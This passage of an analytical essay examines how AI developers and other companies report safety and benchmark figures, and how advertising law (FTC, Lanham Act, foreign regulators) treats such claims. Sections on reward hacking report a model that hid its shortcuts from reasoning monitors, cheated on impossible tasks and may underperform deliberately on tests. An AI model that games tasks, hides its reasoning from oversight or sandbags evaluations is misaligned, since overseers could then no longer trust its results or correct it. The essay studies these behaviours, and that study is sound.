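so the chance of succeeding at least once is about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 99% before the 500th. A reader who takes "1%" to mean that the safeguards stop 99% of attackers has confused attempts with people.

Real attempts are not independent, and the average success rate doesn't show how they depend on each other. One model might let each harmful request through with a 1% chance, while another might always answer one wording in a hundred and never the other 99. Both have a 1% success rate. Repeating a refused request eventually works on the first model but never on the second. However, if someone finds the wording that works on the second model and posts it online, everyone who uses it succeeds. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their success rate may rise as they continue. A developer could be more informative by publishing how many attackers succeeded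 within a stated number of attempts or hours.

### What zero failures can show

Developers like to report that a test found no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that a clean result still leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

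because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. No failures in 100 trials therefore means that the rate is probably below 3%. To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

After 100 failed attacks, testers cannot exclude a success rate of about 3% per attempt. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A test in which all 100 attacks fail therefore provides very little evidence that a system would withstand an attacker willing to make 100 more.

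The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble what will happen after release. For example, thirty thousand failed attempts by an automated script don't put an upper limit on how often a skilled chemist with a new idea would succeed.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes some of the most detailed accident statistics of any AI developer. In September 2026 it announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The analysis covers 271 million driverless miles. That works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,030 for human drivers over the same distance, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

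Waymo's claim of 841 avoided crashes compares the 185 crashes that happened with an estimated 1,030 for human drivers, so it depends on how Waymo estimated the human rate. The number of avoided crashes also grows with mileage. If Waymo drives twice as far at the same level of safety, it can announce twice as many. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, writes that Waymo had not previously presented its record as a number of avoided accidents, and cautions that the results depend on the method. Her headline refers to 841 injuries, but her summary refers to 841 crashes with injuries. These are different counts, since one crash can injure several people.

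Other true figures about the same cars range from 68% to 95%. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), the advantage is larger when Waymo counts only serious crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found a smaller advantage in an independent study in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's figures imply almost the same human rate for injury crashes alone, so the two analyses evidently count differently. The average also hides differences between cities. Waymo did worse in Austin, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Still, an independent study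 that finds a large advantage is good evidence that the advantage is real, even if its exact size is uncertain.

Deaths are too rare to show much yet about whether self-driving cars are safer than average drivers. Americans die in traffic at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, even a record of no deaths in 271 million miles would only show that the cars' rate is probably below 1.1, a limit barely under the national average.

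Critics of Tesla's safety figures object to how the company compared its cars with the national average. For years, Tesla's quarterly reports gave the miles driven per crash with its driver-assistance software on, beside a much lower national average. Drivers used the software mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are lower. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint went off, while the national average came from crashes reported to the police, which include many milder ones. Teslas are also newer than the average car. And because a human supervises the software, the figure measures the driver and software together, whereas Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel.

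An unfair comparison can make a driver-assistance system look much safer than it is, as a made-up example shows. Suppose ordinary drivers have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 4 on city streets, and drive 30% of their miles on highways. Their overall rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. If the system prevents no crashes but 90% of the miles driven with it are on highways, its rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, which is 58% lower. If the manufacturer then counts only the system's crashes that set off an airbag, and half of them do, its rate falls to 0.65, which is 79% below the ordinary drivers' rate for all crashes. Comparing the same kind of crash on the same mix of roads would show no reduction.

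Federal crash reports help with the numerator of a crash rate. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars and crashes in which a driver-assistance system was running within 30 seconds of impact. Tesla used a five-second window in its own reports. The agency publishes the data, so outsiders can examine crashes that a company did not select. But the reports don't include miles driven, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from them alone. The reports can also make a careful company look worse, because a company whose cars transmit data automatically will learn about, and therefore report, more of its crashes.

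### A measure that improved while the behaviour got worse

Some safety figures measure signs of a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. For example, AI models in training sometimes find a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and one way to catch it is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), described a small training run, separate from any model Google sells, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent. Anyone tracking only that number would have reported a large improvement. Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common,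 and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 460 for every 1,000 original shortcuts. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so Google attributed the change to the pressure on the reasoning. This was a single small run, and the size of the effect may differ in larger models, but the increase is a reason for caution about any figure that developers also train against.

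Direct measurements of cheating also depend on the test. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists cheating rates on tasks that testers had made impossible, so that a model could appear to succeed only by cheating. The model cheated on 37.5% of the impossible coding tasks, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. On impossible computer-use tasks, the rates were 13.3% and 3.8%. Anthropic could truthfully advertise any of these four rates, but none of them measures how often the model cheats on tasks it can do honestly.

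### Why a danger threshold rewards weak tests

The leading developers' safety frameworks require stronger safeguards before release for a model that crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. Developers therefore often publish whether a model crossed the threshold instead of a rate. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, for example, reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group determined that the two models did not reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

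Such a verdict can describe the test results accurately and still be wrong about the model. When a company markets a model, its staff look for the settings that raise the score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. The company has less reason to do this when it tests whether a model can help to build a weapon, because better settings can only raise the measured danger, which may delay the launch or add expensive safeguards. A team that runs out of time before trying better prompts will report a lower score in good faith.

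Developers also have reasons not to understate danger. A false all-clear could lead to a disaster they are blamed for, and critics suspect that some companies exaggerate danger to make their products sound powerful. But a launch is close and a disaster is hypothetical, so I expect weak tests to be the more common error.

Testers can also lower a score by leaving the safeguards on, since a refusal looks like a lack of knowledge. Switching the safeguards off doesn't fully solve this. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without them, perhaps because the extra training that removes refusals also damages ability. A model might also hold back on its own if it recognises a test. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and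 nuclear risks.

A claim that a model falls below a safety threshold is also of little use to readers if the threshold isn't public. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard and announced that it had ruled out the need for Level 4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company's policy did not publicly define Level 4, although Anthropic had promised a definition by then in the 2023 version. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. That explains the missing definition, but readers still couldn't check what Anthropic had ruled out.

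### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological tests, addresses several of these weaknesses. A reviewer scores a report on 28 criteria, giving one point, half a point or nothing for each.

One criterion is that a developer should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether it chose them before running the test. Choosing them beforehand prevents the developer from changing them after seeing an inconvenient result. In the standard's invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because novices with a science degree score 60%. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of danger and calls for more testing.

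Other criteria cover the ways a low score can arise. Besides the elicitation and the active safeguards, the developer should describe how the tested version differs from the released one. It should give the number of questions and, if it used only part of a longer test, how it chose them. It should report the uncertainty and a human baseline, or explain why a baseline would not make sense. If an AI model graded the answers, the developer should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. The developer should also say what evidence would overturn its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. All of this has to be in one document, so a human baseline in the benchmark's original paper earns no credit unless the developer repeats it.

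Developers may withhold proprietary methods and details that could help someone make a weapon. They can publish a sample question with the pathogen and laboratory steps blacked out, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. They lose no points for an omission if an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen the details and supplied a statement. Readers then have to rely on that party being independent and thorough.

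STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to decide whether a model is safe. Judging the tests is a job for outside reviewers such as METR. The first version was also designed only for benchmarks, not for studies in which people work with a model, such as the bacteriophage study of Mythos 5.2, although such studies may come closer to showing what a model would add to a real attacker's abilities.

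## When a published figure is deceptive advertising

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in American commerce, and it applies to AI models as it does to other products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, has acted against several companies that advertised accuracy they could not support. Most were small, and none developed leading models. State attorneys general, competitors and customers can also sue a company over a false figure under other laws with similar tests.

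### The FTC's test

The FTC still applies the test for deception in its 1983 policy statement (FTC, 1983). A company breaks the law if it makes a claim or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and if the claim or omission is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who was deceived or prove that the company intended to deceive.

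Claims can be express or implied. "Our model scored 96.0% on GPQA" is an express claim. A developer that prints its rivals' scores in the same row also implies that the tests were comparable. The FTC can often identify an implied claim from the advertisement itself, considering the whole document and how its parts are arranged. When the meaning is less obvious, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey of how consumers understood the ad.

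An omission is deceptive only if it makes something else misleading. The FTC rejected a proposal to require nutrition information in advertisements, explaining that the need for disclosure would depend on what the advertiser had claimed about nutrition. By the same reasoning, OpenAI did not deceive anyone merely by publishing no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. A developer would more likely be deceiving people if it claimed that its model led the field in professional work but left out a test of such work on which the model did badly.

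The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression on a reasonable reader, considering "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", including the fine print. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many people only glance at headlines. A disclosure also has to be legible and understandable. OpenAI's footnote to Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 was legible, but only a reader who knew a good deal about test setups could have guessed from it that the other scores came from a different setup.

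Under the reasonableness standard, advertisers aren't liable for silly readings of their claims. In a 1963 decision, the FTC observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and that a baker isn't liable for their mistake. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC also considers the audience, so it would judge a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. It would judge a chart in technical documentation for engineers less strictly than the same chart on a billboard.

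Materiality is rarely hard to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a company is unlikely to pay to advertise something buyers don't care about. It also presumes that claims about a product's central characteristics are material, and performance is clearly a central characteristic of an AI model.

### Evidence before the claim

A company can also break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) confirmed that advertisers must have a reasonable basis, known as substantiation, for any objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasons that anyone who states a fact about a product implies that they have grounds for it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the grounds were missing. If later evidence proves the claim true, the FTC will often drop the matter, but the company has still broken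 the rule.

How much evidence a company needs depends first on how much it tells the public it has. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least those tests or studies. This rule applies to nearly every benchmark claim, because a score refers to a test. A developer that writes "tests show our model codes better than its rivals" therefore needs a test that compares those models on coding, and a test of something narrower is not enough.

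When an advertiser does not mention its evidence, the FTC decides how much it needs by weighing several factors, including the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and the amount that experts in the field think reasonable. A developer would need more evidence to advertise a model for answering medical questions than one for writing birthday poems. Cost gives developers little excuse for lacking evidence, since they have usually run the test already and only need to keep records of how they did it.

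The law firm Kelley Drye advises in *Advertising and Marketing Standards* that tests should fit the specific claim and that results should be statistically significant at the 95% level. Many of the leads that developers announce are too small to be significant at that level. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, cautions in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the evidence needed to support AI performance claims is not yet settled, though it will probably include information about how the company trained and tested the model.

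### Boasts, half-truths and measurements

Some advertising claims are literally false, such as a score the model never got. Others are literally true but leave a false impression, as when a developer presents scores from two test setups side by side. Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that nobody relies on it, and the FTC generally does not act against it.

Courts look at whether a claim is specific enough to measure. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a filing by a technology policy think tank, gives the example of PragerU, a conservative media company that sued YouTube for breaking its promises about free expression. An appeals court dismissed the claim because nobody could measure a line like "everyone deserves to have a voice".

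"98% accurate" is a measurable claim. A company that advertises it needs a test with that result on the kind of material its customers will use.

"Our most capable model" compares a developer's products with one another, and the developer can usually support it. "The most capable model" is harder to classify. On its own, it is probably puffery, since "capable" could mean almost anything. Above a bar chart in which the developer's model has the tallest bar, it starts to look like a claim that the model outperformed its competitors. The FTC also considered context when a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle". It held that the phrase was not harmless puffery because, among the seller's other exaggerations, it would lead people to believe the antenna was better than others.

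"PhD-level" sounds like a boast, but it compares the model with a real group of people whose work someone could test. DoNotPay made a similar comparison when it sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in a 2025 settlement. By the same logic, a developer that sells its model as a PhD-level scientist would need a comparison on scientific work, and a high GPQA score would not be enough.

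### Workado and IntelliVision

Workado sold subscriptions to a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The high number seems to have come from a narrower task. The FTC alleged in its complaint that Workado's model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, although the company told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Workado had not checked whether the accuracy held for marketing copy and other plain writing, the kind of text its customers mostly submitted. Workado did not build the model itself. CyberScoop, a news site, reported that the company took it from Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, and also offered a product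 to make AI text "undetectable".

Workado settled in 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) bars it from advertising the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and required it to email its customers about the settlement and send the FTC four yearly compliance reports. Workado paid nothing, but each later violation could cost it up to $53,088.

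The case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software for home security systems, concerned its claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, though it gave no specific figure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests and publicly ranks facial recognition algorithms, and Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* recounts the FTC's allegation that IntelliVision's were not among the 100 best as of 19 December 2023. AI developers' products are also publicly ranked, so a court could check a claim to be "among the most accurate" in the same way.

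IntelliVision had also advertised that it trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them, and that it had no adequate evidence for its claim of zero gender or racial bias. A claim of zero bias is hard to support, because a company would need large tests of every group to rule out even modest differences. The final order, like Workado's, limits what IntelliVision can claim in future.

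### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, investigated the company under the state's deceptive trade practices law and announced a settlement in September 2024. He alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

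By the 3/n rule, reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support such a rate. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. Software could check them faster, but then the figure would depend on how many errors the software misses. The rate also depends on how the company defines "severe", since it can lower the rate by classing more errors as minor.

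Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures and paid no penalty. For five years, it had to either explain what any metric it advertised means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to verify it. For AI developers, these terms may be more useful than a fine because outsiders could then check the figures. Under the same terms, OpenAI would have had to explain how it calculated Astra's hallucination rate or pay an auditor to verify it.

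### Intel and the tilted benchmark

The FTC's closest precedent for AI benchmarks is its case against Intel. In December 2009 it charged Intel with using unfair methods against rival chipmakers, mostly over its dealings with computer manufacturers. Part of the complaint concerned Intel's compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip. According to the FTC, software built with this compiler checked who had made the chip it was running on and often used slower instructions on rivals' chips, even if those chips could have handled the fast instructions it used on Intel's.

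Some benchmark publishers built their tests with Intel's compiler. Intel's chips scored better partly because of the compiler, and Intel promoted the results without disclosing this. The scores were real, but the FTC charged that buyers would take them as a fair comparison of chips.

Intel settled in August 2010 without admitting a violation. It agreed to tell software developers that its compiler might not optimise fully for other companies' chips, and to set up a $10 million fund for those who wanted to rebuild their programs with another compiler. Intel could keep advertising the same scores, but its performance claims had to carry a notice warning that the tests might favour Intel chips.

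The FTC's case against Intel applies only partly to AI developers. Intel allegedly slowed its rivals' chips, whereas a developer that runs its own model in a better setup doesn't impair competing models. But the case shows that the FTC can object to a correct benchmark result when the advertiser knows of a hidden advantage and buyers don't.

### Productivity claims and missing features

Companies often settle advertising disputes in the US without the government. The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body, reviews claims that competitors challenge or that its staff select. Participation is voluntary, but if a company refuses, NAD can refer it to the FTC, which makes its own decision.

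In June 2025 NAD reviewed Microsoft's advertising for Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. Microsoft had advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of users said they were more productive after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks, respectively. The figures came from a study that asked people how productive they felt. NAD found that the study did not show how much work they got done, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose the basis for it. Microsoft disagreed but said it would comply. An accurate survey figure can therefore still give buyers an impression that the survey doesn't support.

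Private lawsuits can cost more. Apple advertised the iPhone 16 with AI features that included a much improved version of its assistant Siri, then postponed the Siri improvements in March 2025. Buyers sued, and in May 2026 Apple agreed to a $250 million settlement. The plaintiffs did not have to argue over test setups because the dispute was about features Apple had not delivered. A class action over a benchmark score would be harder, because each buyer's loss would depend on how much less the phone or subscription was worth at the true score. Intel did settle one such suit in 2014, over benchmarks for its Pentium 4 chip, and buyers could claim $15 each.

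### Lawsuits between competitors

The Lanham Act, a federal law mainly about trademarks, also lets companies, but not consumers, sue rivals for false advertising. The plaintiff has to show that a rival made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising, that the statement deceived or could deceive a substantial share of its audience, and that it mattered to their buying decisions. The advertising must also cross state lines, as advertising on a website does, and the plaintiff must have lost sales or reputation because of it.

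If a statement is literally false, courts usually presume that it deceives people. If it is true but misleading, the plaintiff normally needs a survey to show how buyers understood it. Courts have sometimes accepted surveys in which only 15 to 20% of people took away the false message.

Competitors also have a heavier burden than the FTC, because they usually have to prove that a claim is false, not just that the advertiser had no evidence for it. But if the claim cites tests, a competitor can win by showing that the tests don't prove it. In *Castrol v. Quaker State*, decided in 1992, Quaker State had advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better than other leading brands. The tests showed that the oil reached engine parts faster, but not that it reduced wear, so Castrol won an order stopping the advertisements.

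AI companies have begun to use this law against each other. OpenEvidence and Doximity both offer AI tools that answer doctors' medical questions. OpenEvidence sued Doximity in 2025, and Doximity's counterclaims included false advertising. The dispute began over trade secrets, though, not a test score.

### Britain, the EU and China

The code that the Advertising Standards Authority applies requires British advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has also been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. The nearest British precedent for a model launch is from 2003, when the regulator of television advertising stopped Apple from calling its Power Mac G5 the world's fastest personal computer. It found that independent reviews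 did not support the claim and that the test configurations had favoured the G5 over the computers it was compared with.

In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading statements and omissions, and authorities can require a trader to prove its factual claims. A separate directive allows comparisons with competitors only if they are objective and concern features that people can verify. A rival could use this rule to challenge a benchmark chart, arguing that nobody can verify a score without knowing the test setup. Italy's competition authority applied the unfair practices rules to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek promised better warnings, and the authority closed the case without a fine.

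China's Advertising Law bans terms such as "the best" and "highest level", so a slogan that American law would treat as puffery can be illegal in itself. Advertisers must also ensure that any statistics or survey results they use are accurate, and must name the source. Early AI enforcement has dealt with cruder deceptions. For example, regulators fined a Shanghai company for passing off its own chatbot service as ChatGPT.

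### An invented launch chart

Suppose the developer Larkfield releases a model called Nimbus. Its product page has the headline "The most capable coding model" above a chart of scores on a 500-task benchmark and a button to subscribe for $20 a month. The chart shows Nimbus at 84.2%, Rival A at 82.6% and Rival B at 79.0%. The vertical axis starts at 75%, so the bar for Nimbus is more than twice as tall as the bar for Rival B. Small grey text reads "Nimbus run with extended tools; best result across effort levels". Larkfield copied its rivals' scores from a public leaderboard that uses a plain setup. Its own records show that Nimbus scored 81.4% in that setup.

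The page is advertising because it offers the model for sale. The 84.2% is an express claim, and it is true. The headline and the bars will also lead readers to believe that Nimbus codes better than Rival A and that Larkfield has a fair test to show it. Larkfield never states either claim, but the FTC could probably establish from the page alone that it implies both.

Whether that reading is reasonable depends on who visits the page. Larkfield could argue that its customers are programmers, who know that test setups vary. But even an expert could not tell from the page that the rivals ran without extended tools, because the grey text doesn't mention it. That text is also easy to miss under a large headline.

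The implied comparison is misleading. In the plain setup, Rival A leads by 82.6% to 81.4%, or six tasks out of 500. Even Nimbus's advertised lead of eight tasks is weak evidence. Suppose the two models got different results on 60 tasks, with Nimbus alone solving 34 and Rival A alone solving 26. Sixty tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. On this evidence, the two models are about equally good at these tasks.

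Larkfield therefore also has a substantiation problem. It has a test that supports "Nimbus solved 84.2% of these tasks with our tools", but none that supports "Nimbus codes better than Rival A". Its own records are evidence against the second claim and would hurt the company badly in a lawsuit.

Performance is a central characteristic of a coding model, so the FTC would presume that the claim is material. The FTC looks at whether a claim affects people's choices, and being first on the chart probably does, even if no customer would notice a difference of one or two points, as Larkfield might argue.

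Larkfield has one better defence, which is that a programmer could try both models in a day. The FTC is slower to bring a case over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who disappoints customers will lose them. The FTC might therefore not pursue Larkfield, but Rival A could still sue. It would have to show that it lost sales because of the chart, which is difficult when customers have many reasons to choose a model.

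Larkfield could avoid most of this risk by running all three models in one setup, or by labelling each bar with its setup. It would also have to drop the headline or find better evidence for it.

### No frontier benchmark case yet

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have found a leading AI developer's benchmark score deceptive, although the FTC opened an investigation of AI developers that year. The scores are usually accurate, and the developers disclose much of the setup somewhere. Rivals also have reason not to sue, because a developer that sued over a best-of-several score would invite a counterclaim over its own charts. Doximity, for example, filed a counterclaim when OpenEvidence sued it. Launch charts often go out of date within weeks, long before a court could rule on them.

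### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a different theory of deception for AI in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which followed an executive order of December 2025. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that earlier FTC cases were mostly about claims of what an AI product could do, while the proposal is about the hidden aims of the product's designers.

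The FTC argues that AI companies have marketed their systems as giving the best answer they can within technical limits, and that consumers believe this and seldom check the answers. On this view, a company that secretly trains its model to favour another objective over a correct answer has deceived consumers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), an account by an advertising law firm, explains that ordinary hallucinations are not the target because no one designed them. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its other objectives prominently, but not by burying them in its terms of service. The FTC singled out Colorado's AI law, arguing that it could push companies to change correct outputs to avoid unequal results for protected groups.

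The two sitting commissioners, both Republicans, voted for the proposal. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final statement would create no new legal duties. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, calls a policy statement the least binding of the FTC's tools.

In TechFreedom's comments, Szóka and colleagues reject the theory on First Amendment grounds. They argue that the FTC polices commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a sale, and that most AI answers, like encyclopedia articles, are not commercial speech. In their view, the FTC couldn't decide whether a company's promise of accuracy is false without deciding whether the answers are accurate, and the First Amendment doesn't allow it to judge the content of speech in that way. They recall that in 2004 the FTC's chairman refused to investigate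 Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he couldn't do so without evaluating the news itself. They add that encyclopedias promised accuracy and impartiality for a century, and nobody prosecuted them for bias.

They conclude that express claims about accuracy and fairness cannot support a deception case, except where the claim is easy to disprove and concerns health. One of their examples suggests that the exception should be wider. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), a court let the publisher of a diabetes book express its untested medical theories, but found its advertising deceptive where it said the method was "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, because no such test existed. A judge can find out whether a test exists, and what its result was, without deciding what is true about diabetes. The same goes for a benchmark score. The answer key determines which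 answers count as correct, so the FTC only has to check whether the model got the score and whether the developer described the test fairly.

Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Szóka and colleagues are probably right that the FTC couldn't prove or disprove "accurate" there without grading answers on every subject. That argument is weaker for a published hallucination rate of 4.2%, which is a measured figure.

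Sayyed (2026), a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, takes a middle position in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. He agrees that the agency went too far by reading a single industry-wide promise into slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket", which he considers puffery. He would require evidence, for each company, of what consumers understood. But he thinks ordinary deception law applies unchanged to express claims that can be disproved, such as that a product replaces a lawyer or detects weapons. His examples include Workado and IntelliVision, neither of which was a health case.

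Other critics dispute the FTC's idea of accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that correcting bias doesn't make a system less accurate. *A View from DC*, a column from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, points out that "truth and accuracy" could mean fidelity to the training data, even if skewed, or to the world. On the other side, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical help.

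Szóka and colleagues also trust the market to correct false claims, since anyone can put the same question to several AI services and compare the answers. This works for tone or political slant, which users can see for themselves, but it works badly for error rates. Someone who asks 50 questions would get about two wrong answers from a model with a 4.2% hallucination rate and one from a model with a 2% rate, and would have to recognise the errors to tell the models apart. Szóka and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that only 8.7% of users check the facts and claims that matter in their conversations with Claude. They use it to argue that the FTC has no evidence of what consumers expect, but it also suggests that most users would never notice if a published error rate were wrong.

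## Safety figures that are not advertising

The FTC's completed AI cases have concerned sales claims, but developers publish most of their safety figures in system cards, research papers and risk reports that offer nothing for sale. American authorities' ability to act on a false figure in these documents depends largely on whether a court would call the document commercial speech, because the Constitution protects much noncommercial speech even when it is false.

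The leading case on false speech is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez lied at a public meeting about holding the Medal of Honor, and the Supreme Court held that the law making such lies a crime was unconstitutional. *ICLE Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression*, a response by the think tank International Center for Law & Economics to the FTC's proposed accuracy statement, explains that under *Alvarez* the government can punish certain traditional kinds of falsehood, such as fraud, defamation, perjury and lies to government officials, but generally can't punish a statement just for being false. This protection doesn't cover commercial speech, which authorities may ban if it is misleading.

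### How courts recognise commercial speech

Core commercial speech proposes a sale, which a price list clearly does and a 200-page system card does not. The Supreme Court widened the category of commercial speech in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983). Youngs made condoms and wanted to mail the public pamphlets, including one about venereal disease that mentioned the company only at the end.

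The Court considered whether the pamphlets were advertisements (Youngs conceded that they were), whether they referred to a specific product, and whether the company had an economic motive for mailing them. No single factor was enough, and the Court did not require all three in every case, but together they made the pamphlets commercial speech, even though the pamphlets also discussed public health. Youngs still won because the information was truthful and the government's reasons for banning it were too weak.

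California's courts go further. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike denied this in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike for false advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements were commercial speech. It reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to promote its sales, and was addressing customers or people likely to influence them, such as reporters and reviewers.

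The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. Federal courts don't have to follow the Californian test, but it matters to AI developers because so many are based in California. Critics object that the test puts one side of a public argument at a disadvantage. If METR criticised a risk report and the developer answered with its own numbers, false advertising law might apply to the developer's numbers but not to METR's.

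### Scientific papers and sales brochures

A developer could also defend a figure as science. ONY and Chiesi made competing lung treatments for premature babies. Chiesi paid for a study that found fewer deaths among babies who received its drug, and its American distributor, Cornerstone, promoted the resulting journal article. ONY sued, arguing among other things that competent scientists would have included variables the article omitted.

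In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York rejected ONY's false advertising claim over a scientific article. It held that a conclusion on a question scientists still dispute can't be false advertising if the data are not fraudulent and the article describes the data and methods accurately. The court reasoned that other scientists were better placed than a jury to judge the argument. It also protected Cornerstone's promotion of the article, because ONY had not shown that Cornerstone misstated the article's conclusions.

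PlastiPure, which sold technology for making safer plastics, and a sister company published a peer-reviewed paper on plastics that release chemicals that act like oestrogen. PlastiPure then put a chart in a sales brochure suggesting that Tritan, a plastic made by Eastman, released such chemicals. Eastman sued over the sales material but not the paper. A jury found the claims false, and in *Eastman v. PlastiPure* (2014) a federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld an order against repeating them in marketing, though PlastiPure could still make its case in journals. PlastiPure argued that judges should stay out of a scientific debate, but the court held that a claim in an advertisement doesn't become immune because scientists disagree about it.

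In 1985, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds paid newspapers to print an essay called "Of Cigarettes and Science." The FTC alleged that the essay misrepresented a large trial on heart disease. An administrative judge dismissed the case because he considered the essay protected opinion, but the commissioners revived it in 1988 and the company later settled. Drug regulators separate scientific exchange from promotion.

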